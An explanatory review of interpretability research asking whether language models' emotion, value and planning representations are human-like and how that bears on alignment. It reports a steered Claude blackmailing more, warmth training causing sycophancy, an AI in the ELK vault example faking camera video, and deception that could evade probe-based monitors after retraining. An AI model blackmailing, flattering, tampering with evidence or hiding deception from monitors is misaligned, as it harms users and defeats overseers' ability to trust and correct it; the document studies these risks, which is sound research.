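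None of this shows how much the model normally relies on the vectors. Even steering away from "desperate" is not equivalent to removing the vector's activity (ablation), because steering can push the activation well past zero. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (Khan, Ather and colleagues, 2026) ablated emotion directions in two small Qwen2.5 models that judged whether tweets were positive or negative. A probe given only the activity along eight emotion directions classified about 90% of the tweets correctly. But removing those directions lowered the models' accuracy by only 2.39 and 1.10 percentage points more than equally large random changes did. On film reviews, the extra drop was even smaller and not statistically significant. The result doesn't contradict the steering experiments, because these models and this task are much simpler than Claude and blackmail.

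### A lasting state, or the emotion of the moment?

Sofroniew and colleagues found that their emotion vectors track whichever emotion is relevant to the current text and the words about to follow, whereas a person who has just had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. The model uses the same vectors for the emotions of the user, the assistant and characters in stories. If the assistant writes a story about a frightened child, the "afraid" vector can become active for the child and fade when the story ends.

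The researchers also looked for a lasting state directly. They trained a probe on dialogues in which a speaker has one of 15 emotions but may hide it or talk about something else. Its accuracy on new dialogues of the same kinds was between 39% and 83%, compared with 7% for guessing. It failed on ordinary documents, where the passages that activated it most had little discernible emotional content. This suggests that it had learned quirks of the training dialogues. A lasting state could still exist in a nonlinear form, or the model could retrieve the emotion when needed from the numbers it stores for earlier tokens.

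*Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026) found that those stored numbers can preserve an emotional trace. Open models wrote passages about two "zones" with meaningless names. The researchers then had each model reprocess its own text, and steered it toward positive or negative emotion only during the passages about one zone. With steering off, the model chose a zone to continue in. The text was the same in every condition, but in five of seven models the choice shifted with the direction and strength of the earlier steering. The effect was about as large when the passages described someone else's visit, so the trace seems to mark the zone as good or bad for anyone rather than record one character's mood.

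### How human is the influence?

The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, argue that the vectors are better described as representations of emotion concepts than as functional emotions. They note that brain activity varies widely between instances of the same human emotion, whereas the study presents one consistent vector for each emotion. But averaging 1,200 stories produces a single vector however much the individual cases vary, which weakens this objection.

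Goldenberg and Gross's other, more serious objection is that Claude shows no reorganization like the one fear causes in people, only a change in what it is likely to write. Human fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares a person to act, and these changes last for a whole episode. Goldenberg and Gross argue partly from the model's fixed structure, but the words that a transformer's attention heads draw on vary with its activations. Researchers could therefore measure whether steering toward "afraid" concentrates attention on the threatening parts of a text, and for how long.

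The steering results mostly go in the direction we would expect of a person, but that is a loose standard. Steering away from "nervous" increased blackmail, which makes sense if nervousness holds people back. If it had reduced blackmail, we could have said that nervous people act rashly. Sofroniew and colleagues did not compare the model with data on what people do in these situations.

A stricter test would start from a theory of how people get from a situation to an emotion and then to an action. Goldenberg and Gross draw on *appraisal theory*, which holds that an emotion depends on how a person judges the situation, including who caused it. Suppose a character in a story loses a friend over a broken promise. We would expect the character to feel guilty and try to make amends if they broke the promise, but to feel angry and confront the friend if the friend broke it. An interchange intervention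 could take the model's representation of who broke the promise from the second version and insert it into the first. If the model follows the theory, its answer should change from "guilty" to "angry" and the predicted action should change to match, while its answers about what the promise was should stay the same. People's answers to the same stories would show whether the theory describes people correctly.

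## Which level matters for alignment

The broken-promise experiment would show whether Claude's emotion concepts lead to the actions that appraisal theory predicts for people, but a developer may never need to know that. Predicting the side effects of training requires a different level of human-likeness in a model's internals than teaching the model someone's values, monitoring it for deception or changing its goals.

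### Predicting how training generalizes

Developers write down the values they want a model to follow and train it on examples, but training for one value can change how the model treats others. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) cite research in which models trained to be warmer and more empathetic became sycophantic and made substantially more errors. They tested whether the geometry of a model's representations can predict such side effects before training.

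They took 66 values from the constitution that Anthropic publishes for Claude. For each of 49 of these values, they trained separate copies of four open models, either on example answers or on pairs of better and worse answers. They then gave every copy scenarios in which two values recommend different actions. If a model followed a value in a share a of the relevant scenarios before training and a′ afterwards, the effect of the training on that value is

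G = (a′ − a) / (1 − a) if a′ ≥ a, and G = (a′ − a) / a otherwise.

Suppose a model sides with honesty 40% of the time. If training it to be tactful raises this to 70%, G is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. If the training lowers it to 20%, G is −0.2/0.4 = −0.5.

One method gives each value a concept vector, which is the difference in average activation between responses that support the value and responses that oppose it. The method predicts that training on one value will most strengthen the values whose vectors point in a similar direction. Across all pairs of values, the best activation-based methods had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the measured effects. Comparing written descriptions of the values with a standard text-embedding model gave a correlation of 0.05. Similarity is the same in both directions, but training effects are not. For example, training for tact may strengthen honesty more than training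 for honesty strengthens tact. This asymmetry limits the correlation to about 0.89 for any similarity score.

The same vectors helped predict how reliably a model returns to a combination of values after a reply that violates them. Liu and colleagues trained 64 copies of one model on six randomly chosen values each, then inserted a reply that violated those values into the conversation and let the model continue. Copies whose six vectors were more alike returned to their values more often (ρ = 0.43). Similarity between the descriptions of the values did not significantly predict how often the copies returned to them (ρ = 0.12).

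So the model's own geometry matters for this task. The study used no human similarity judgments, so it can't show whether human-like geometry would have predicted the effects better or worse. A text-embedding model's comparison of two short descriptions is a poor substitute for people's judgments of how similar honesty and tact are. Asking people which values go together, and correlating their answers with G, would fill this gap.

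Part of the advantage also came from using examples. The text-embedding model did far better when it compared example responses instead of descriptions, though still significantly worse than the best activation-based methods. A correlation of 0.45 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the ranks. A developer could use predictions this accurate to decide which side effects to test for first, but would still need to run the tests.

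### Learning human values from few examples

The case for human-like geometry is strongest when a system has to learn what people want. In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) imagine a household robot that is penalized for stealing candy. Its owner wants it to infer that other thefts are also wrong, without having to commit them.

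Whether the robot does so depends on which actions it treats as similar. Suppose it knows that stealing candy scores 20 out of 100 and sharing lunch scores 80, and it estimates a new action's score as a weighted average of these, with more weight on the more similar action. If it judges stealing a wallet by putting a weight of 0.9 on stealing candy and 0.1 on sharing lunch, it predicts 26 and doesn't take the wallet. If the weights are 0.4 and 0.6, perhaps because wallets and lunches are both things people carry to work, it predicts 56 and may take the wallet.

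Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, give a more general argument. A teacher conveys where a new object belongs by answering questions such as "Is it more like a dog or more like a car?" The student interprets the answers using its own similarities. If teacher and student disagree on a share ε of such comparisons, each answer carries

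C = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

bits of usable information. With no disagreement, C is 1. With 10% disagreement it is 0.53, so the student needs almost twice as many answers. At 50% it is zero. At 90% it is back to 0.53, because a student that is nearly always wrong can reverse what it hears. The theory therefore predicts a U-shaped relationship, with the slowest learning at middling levels of agreement.

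Among 491 vision networks, agreement with human similarity judgments predicted about 20% of the variance in one-shot learning, and the networks with the most and least agreement tended to do better than those in between. A similar pattern appeared on photographs chosen because networks tend to get them wrong. By one measure of agreement, the five most human-like networks classified 60% of these photographs correctly, the five closest to the average 10%, and the five least human-like 31%.

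The left half of the U may have a different cause from the one in the theory. The theory predicts an advantage for students that disagree with people more than half the time, but the statistical test measured distance from the average network, not from 50% agreement. One family of networks, BEiT, had very low agreement and good few-shot learning, so something else about its design or training may explain its success. The benefit of agreement was also smaller on pictures of clothing than on everyday photographs like those used to measure agreement, and smaller still on handwritten digits.

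Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths applied the idea to values. They wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office, and collected human ratings of how moral each action is and how similar each pair is. Simple learning programs chose among the actions and received the human moral ratings as rewards. Each program generalized from these rewards using similarities from one of about twenty language models. Programs whose similarities were closer to the human ones earned higher ratings and took fewer immoral actions, both on the 25 actions they learned from and on the 25 they had not seen. The result held for most of ten values, including honesty and fairness. For judgments of how difficult an action is, more human-like similarities gave no significant advantage on new actions, perhaps because difficulty varies so much from person to person.

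But people who judge how similar two actions are probably consider whether both are wrong, so human similarities may already contain much of the information in the morality scores. In the earlier simulations, Wynn and colleagues computed the ideal similarities directly from those scores, so the overlap was complete. As a check, they rewarded programs for the length of an action's description in characters, and human similarities were no longer the best choice. The raters were English-speaking internet users in the United States. Unlike a language model, the programs could not change their similarities as they learned.

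The later retraining by Muttenthaler and colleagues gives better causal evidence, because it changed networks' geometry and then measured few-shot learning. Accuracy rose in most cases, including 2.7-fold for one network on photographs of pets. But learning to recognize breeds is different from learning people's values. A similar experiment for values would retrain a language model on human judgments of how similar actions are, then measure how many corrections it needs from a new user.

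A system may also be able to learn people's values without sharing their geometry or their concepts. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) analyzes systems that infer what a person wants from what the person does. Such a system makes systematic errors if it ignores differences in concepts. For example, if a commuter takes the long way home because she doesn't know that pedestrians can use the alley, an observer who assumes she knows will conclude that she likes the scenery. Rane and colleagues' remedy is to infer the person's concepts and values together. This requires an accurate model of the person's concepts, but the system's own concepts can be quite different. Sucholutsky and Griffiths illustrate how different representations hinder learning with the example of a modern chemist and a sixteenth-century alchemist, who can hardly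 learn from each other. A chemist who had studied alchemy would learn much more from the alchemist, even without believing in alchemy.

### Monitoring with named concepts

In principle, monitoring a model for deception requires only a shared concept, because a feature that indicates deception is useful even if it plays no part in causing it. The feature must still detect deception on inputs unlike those used to label it, which a good label score does not guarantee.

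Probes can read more than single concepts. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) used probes to recover an agent's position, the location of its goal and its multi-step plans from a language model's activations. Before the model reasoned about its next move, the activations preserved longer plans and more about its surroundings. Afterwards, they mainly encoded the next action. A monitor that read the activations only after the reasoning could therefore miss much of the plan.

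*Towards Integrated Alignment* (Reis and La Cava, 2025) points out that methods based on representations mostly detect known concepts, and that some of those concepts may have little bearing on how a model performs its task. Evidence that the model causally uses a concept helps with the second problem. For example, some researchers hope that a model can't deceive people without representing deception, so that monitoring the representation would reveal the deception. If ablating the "deception" feature stops the deception, the hope has some support. If the model deceives people just as well without the feature, further training could suppress the feature while the deception continues, and monitoring would miss it.

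A monitor is therefore more trustworthy when there is evidence that the model uses the monitored concept, even if the model doesn't use it the way people do. Neither kind of evidence helps with a harmful strategy that nobody has a name for. Reis and La Cava recommend combining methods that fail in different ways, including behavioral tests.

### Finding and changing a goal

A developer who wants to change what a model aims at has to find something that the model acts on. Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, proposes a very direct way of doing this, which he calls retargeting the search. He assumes that the model has an internal concept of something worth aiming at, such as what the user intends. He also assumes that it pursues goals with a general-purpose search process, one that can look for ways to reach whatever target it receives. With good enough tools,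 a developer could then:

1. Find the concept.
2. Find the search process.
3. Rewire the search process so that it aims at the concept.

This would be like typing a new address into a car's navigation system, which changes the destination but not how the system finds a route. Shared geometry and shared concepts aren't enough for such a plan. Researchers can recognize a search process only by what it does, and a probe might find a representation of "what the user intends" in a model that uses it only to choose flattering words.

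Wentworth expects that developers would often have to build the target from several of the model's concepts, and to repeat the rewiring during training. His plan doesn't solve the separate problem of choosing the right target, and he doesn't think the plan is robust enough for a superintelligent system, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

The commenters on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* mostly doubted that future models will contain a search process that works for any goal. They argued that search is slow, so training should favor shortcuts, many of which suit only one goal. The chess program Stockfish relies on specialized knowledge about winning. If its goal became keeping as many pawns as possible, its tables of solved endgames would be useless. Wentworth replied that many shortcuts depend on the environment and not on the goal. In a maze, straight-line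 distance helps with finding a path to any destination. He also pointed to people, who switch goals all the time, such as a man whose job ranged from shipping books abroad by Christmas to finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice.

A commenter also noted that the plan needs excellent tools. But in a debate between two AI systems, even a partial finding about what one of them is representing could help a human judge.

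There is some evidence that learned planning concepts can have the causal role this plan needs. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies a small agent that learned a box-pushing game by trial and error. The researchers used probes to get vectors for two concepts related to the agent's plans. In levels designed to contain a shortcut, adding these vectors to the agent's activations made it form and carry out a worse plan. Changing the agent's route in this way is easier than changing its goal, and a language model's goals are much harder to specify than a position on a board.

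Retargeting requires a model to make some human-like inferences about the target, but not to reason like a person in general. Suppose a developer aims a model at "what the user intends". If the model infers that a user who was tricked into agreeing to an outcome intended it, then the model has the wrong target, however well the search works. It doesn't matter whether the model adds numbers by carrying the one, as people do. The useful test is to list the few inferences that define the target and use interventions to check that the model draws them.

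### Reporting what a model knows

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a case in which copying human judgment is the failure. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and carries out the sequence whose predicted video people like best. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the video correctly, the system must represent the tampering internally, so the developers would like to ask it about the diamond.

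They could train a second component, called the *reporter*, to read the system's internals and answer questions, but only on situations in which people know the answer. Two different reporters would do equally well in training. The *direct translator* converts what the system represents into human terms. The *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions.

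| Is the diamond still there? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe and visible | Yes | Yes |
| A thief visibly takes it | No | No |
| A thief takes it and fakes the video undetectably | No | Yes |

The training data cover only the first two rows, where the reporters give the same answers and so have the same loss. If the labelers make mistakes, the human simulator has the lower loss because it copies them. A probe trained on human labels has the same weakness. So does any score that compares a network with human judgments, since the most human-like answer on the third row is wrong.

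Christiano and colleagues want a translation into human concepts, which doesn't require the system to represent the world as people do. In their example, the system might represent what is at each position in space, whereas a person thinks of the diamond as "inside the vault" or "in a robber's pack". The translator could check each position, find the diamond and report which of the person's categories applies. The translator has to be fairly simple, though, because a sufficiently powerful one can supply knowledge that the system lacks.

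Researchers have found problems with proposals for favoring the direct translator. The human simulator ignores most of the system's internal state, so one proposal was to reward reporters whose answers are sensitive to that state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a reporter that would earn this reward without reporting anything about the state. It uses the state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the possible worlds that a person would consider consistent with the video.

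An interchange intervention would be a stricter test, because researchers can predict which way the answer should change. They could run the system on a visible case of tampering, copy the part of its internal state that seems to represent the tampering into an ordinary run, and leave the predicted video unchanged. The direct translator should then report that the camera is unreliable, while the human simulator should not and the random reporter would have no particular reason to. But researchers can find that part of the state only by using cases they understand, and the system might represent undetectable tampering elsewhere. Passing the test would therefore make the direct translator more credible, but would not prove that it can report undetectable tampering, which matters most.

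### Doing without human-likeness

Some researchers think it is a mistake to look for human concepts. In her talk *Alignment and Interpretability*, the computer scientist Been Kim distinguishes what machines know from what humans know, and warns against pretending they are the same. As an example of what people could gain from machine knowledge, she gives move 37, an unexpected move by the Go program AlphaGo in 2016. If people learned the rationale behind such moves, they could do the same in medicine and science.

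Kim has also helped to test whether people can learn a machine's concepts. She, Lisa Schut and other colleagues extracted concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and showed four leading grandmasters positions that illustrate those concepts. The grandmasters became better at solving such positions, which means the human representation moved toward the machine's. This is encouraging, but four grandmasters are a small and unusual sample. Chess also offers a clear standard for whether a concept is good, so a machine's concept of a fair compromise would be harder to check.

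In late 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued for a related view, "pragmatic" interpretability, which measures progress on concrete tasks instead of aiming for a complete account of a network. On this view, a value vector that predicts side effects is useful whether or not it matches anything in a person's mind. But a tool can work on current tasks for reasons that won't hold on later ones, as in the example of the two reporters. Evidence about mechanism is one of the few ways to detect this before the tool fails.

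Human causal roles can also be harmful in themselves. The "desperate" vector made Claude more likely to blackmail, much as desperation might in a person, and a safer model should not preserve that connection. The models trained for warmth resemble a friend who is too kind to correct mistakes. Sucholutsky and Griffiths warn that networks with human-like representations may reproduce or amplify social biases. They add that human similarity judgments help little in fields such as protein folding, where a network should match the laws of physics instead.

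These are good arguments against making human-likeness a goal in its own right, but people still need to be able to predict a model. Human causal roles are convenient because people already know them. People can learn other regularities by experiment, as the study of value vectors shows, but experiments cover only the situations someone thought to try, and an agent that acts for thousands of users will meet many others. In those situations, a familiar pattern of inference is more useful, provided it is one of the better human patterns.

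### What further training does to each level

Whatever a developer establishes about a model may stop being true after more training. Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, compared two ways of improving a finished assistant at mathematics or programming. *Supervised fine-tuning* trains it to reproduce example solutions. *Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* lets it write its own solutions and rewards those that pass an automatic check. They used four open models with up to eight billion parameters and measured 15 kinds of behavior, including refusal of harmful requests, truthfulness and stated interest in power:

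| | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in a score | 5.0 points | 1.5 points |
| Scores that clearly changed | 18 of 60 | 3 of 60 |
| Scores that clearly stayed within 5 points | 32 of 60 | 47 of 60 |
| Learning rate (size of each update) | 1–2 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Number of updates (mathematics, programming) | 351, 420 | 150, 200 |
| Penalty for departing from the original model | None | Small |

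Supervised fine-tuning improved about as many scores as it worsened. What it failed to do was leave them alone.

For seven concepts, including refusal, sycophancy and power-seeking, the researchers also measured the distance between the average activation on positive examples and the average on negative ones. A concept's direction is *compressed* if this distance shrinks. Supervised fine-tuning compressed several directions, including those for refusal and power-seeking, but left others fairly stable. Reinforcement learning largely preserved the directions. Across the trained models, changes in distance correlated with changes in behavior, from 0.57 for coordination with other AI systems to 0.95 for power-seeking.

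The differences in the last three rows of the table would each reduce how much any training method changes a model's concepts, so the smaller change under reinforcement learning may not be due to the method itself. When Elcock and colleagues added a penalty for departing from the original model to supervised fine-tuning in two of the models, the average change in scores fell from 4.7 points to 2.3 at the strongest setting, and the compressed directions partly recovered. That is still more change than under reinforcement learning, but a fair comparison would also match the learning rate and the number of updates. The researchers ran each combination of model, method and dataset only once.

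The measure of compression has limits too. If all activations shrink by a quarter, the distance between the two averages also shrinks by a quarter, but a probe could separate the examples as well as before. The correlations pool checkpoints from different training runs, so they may be strong partly because one method changed both activations and behavior more than the other did. During supervised fine-tuning, some behaviors partly recovered while the activations kept moving away from their starting point. A developer would have had to track both to see that these behaviors were recovering without the model returning to its old state.

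This study examined concept directions, but it didn't compare the models' similarities with people's or intervene on the directions to see whether later layers still used them in the same way. Training could leave the direction for "deception" unchanged but alter what later layers do with it, just as two networks with identical hidden layers can have different readouts. The ratio would stay at 1 and a monitor would still work, but steering the feature might no longer have the effect developers had measured.

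Researchers therefore don't yet know how reinforcement learning affects the causal roles of concepts in language models. The box-pushing agent shows that it can produce concepts that guide behavior, but not what happens to concepts a language model already has. Training in reasoning makes models' choices less like people's, but choices can change for many reasons, so this finding doesn't show whether causal roles have changed. Researchers could find out by repeating the same interchange interventions at several points during training, using the alignment map from the start each time. If the interventions stopped working, they could fit a new map to find out whether the variable had moved or the model had stopped using it. They would also have to vary the reward, because the automatic checks for mathematics and programming are hard to fool. Elcock and colleagues note that imperfect rewards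 can produce sycophancy and deception, and in those cases a developer would most need to know whether the model's concept of deception still plays the same causal role.
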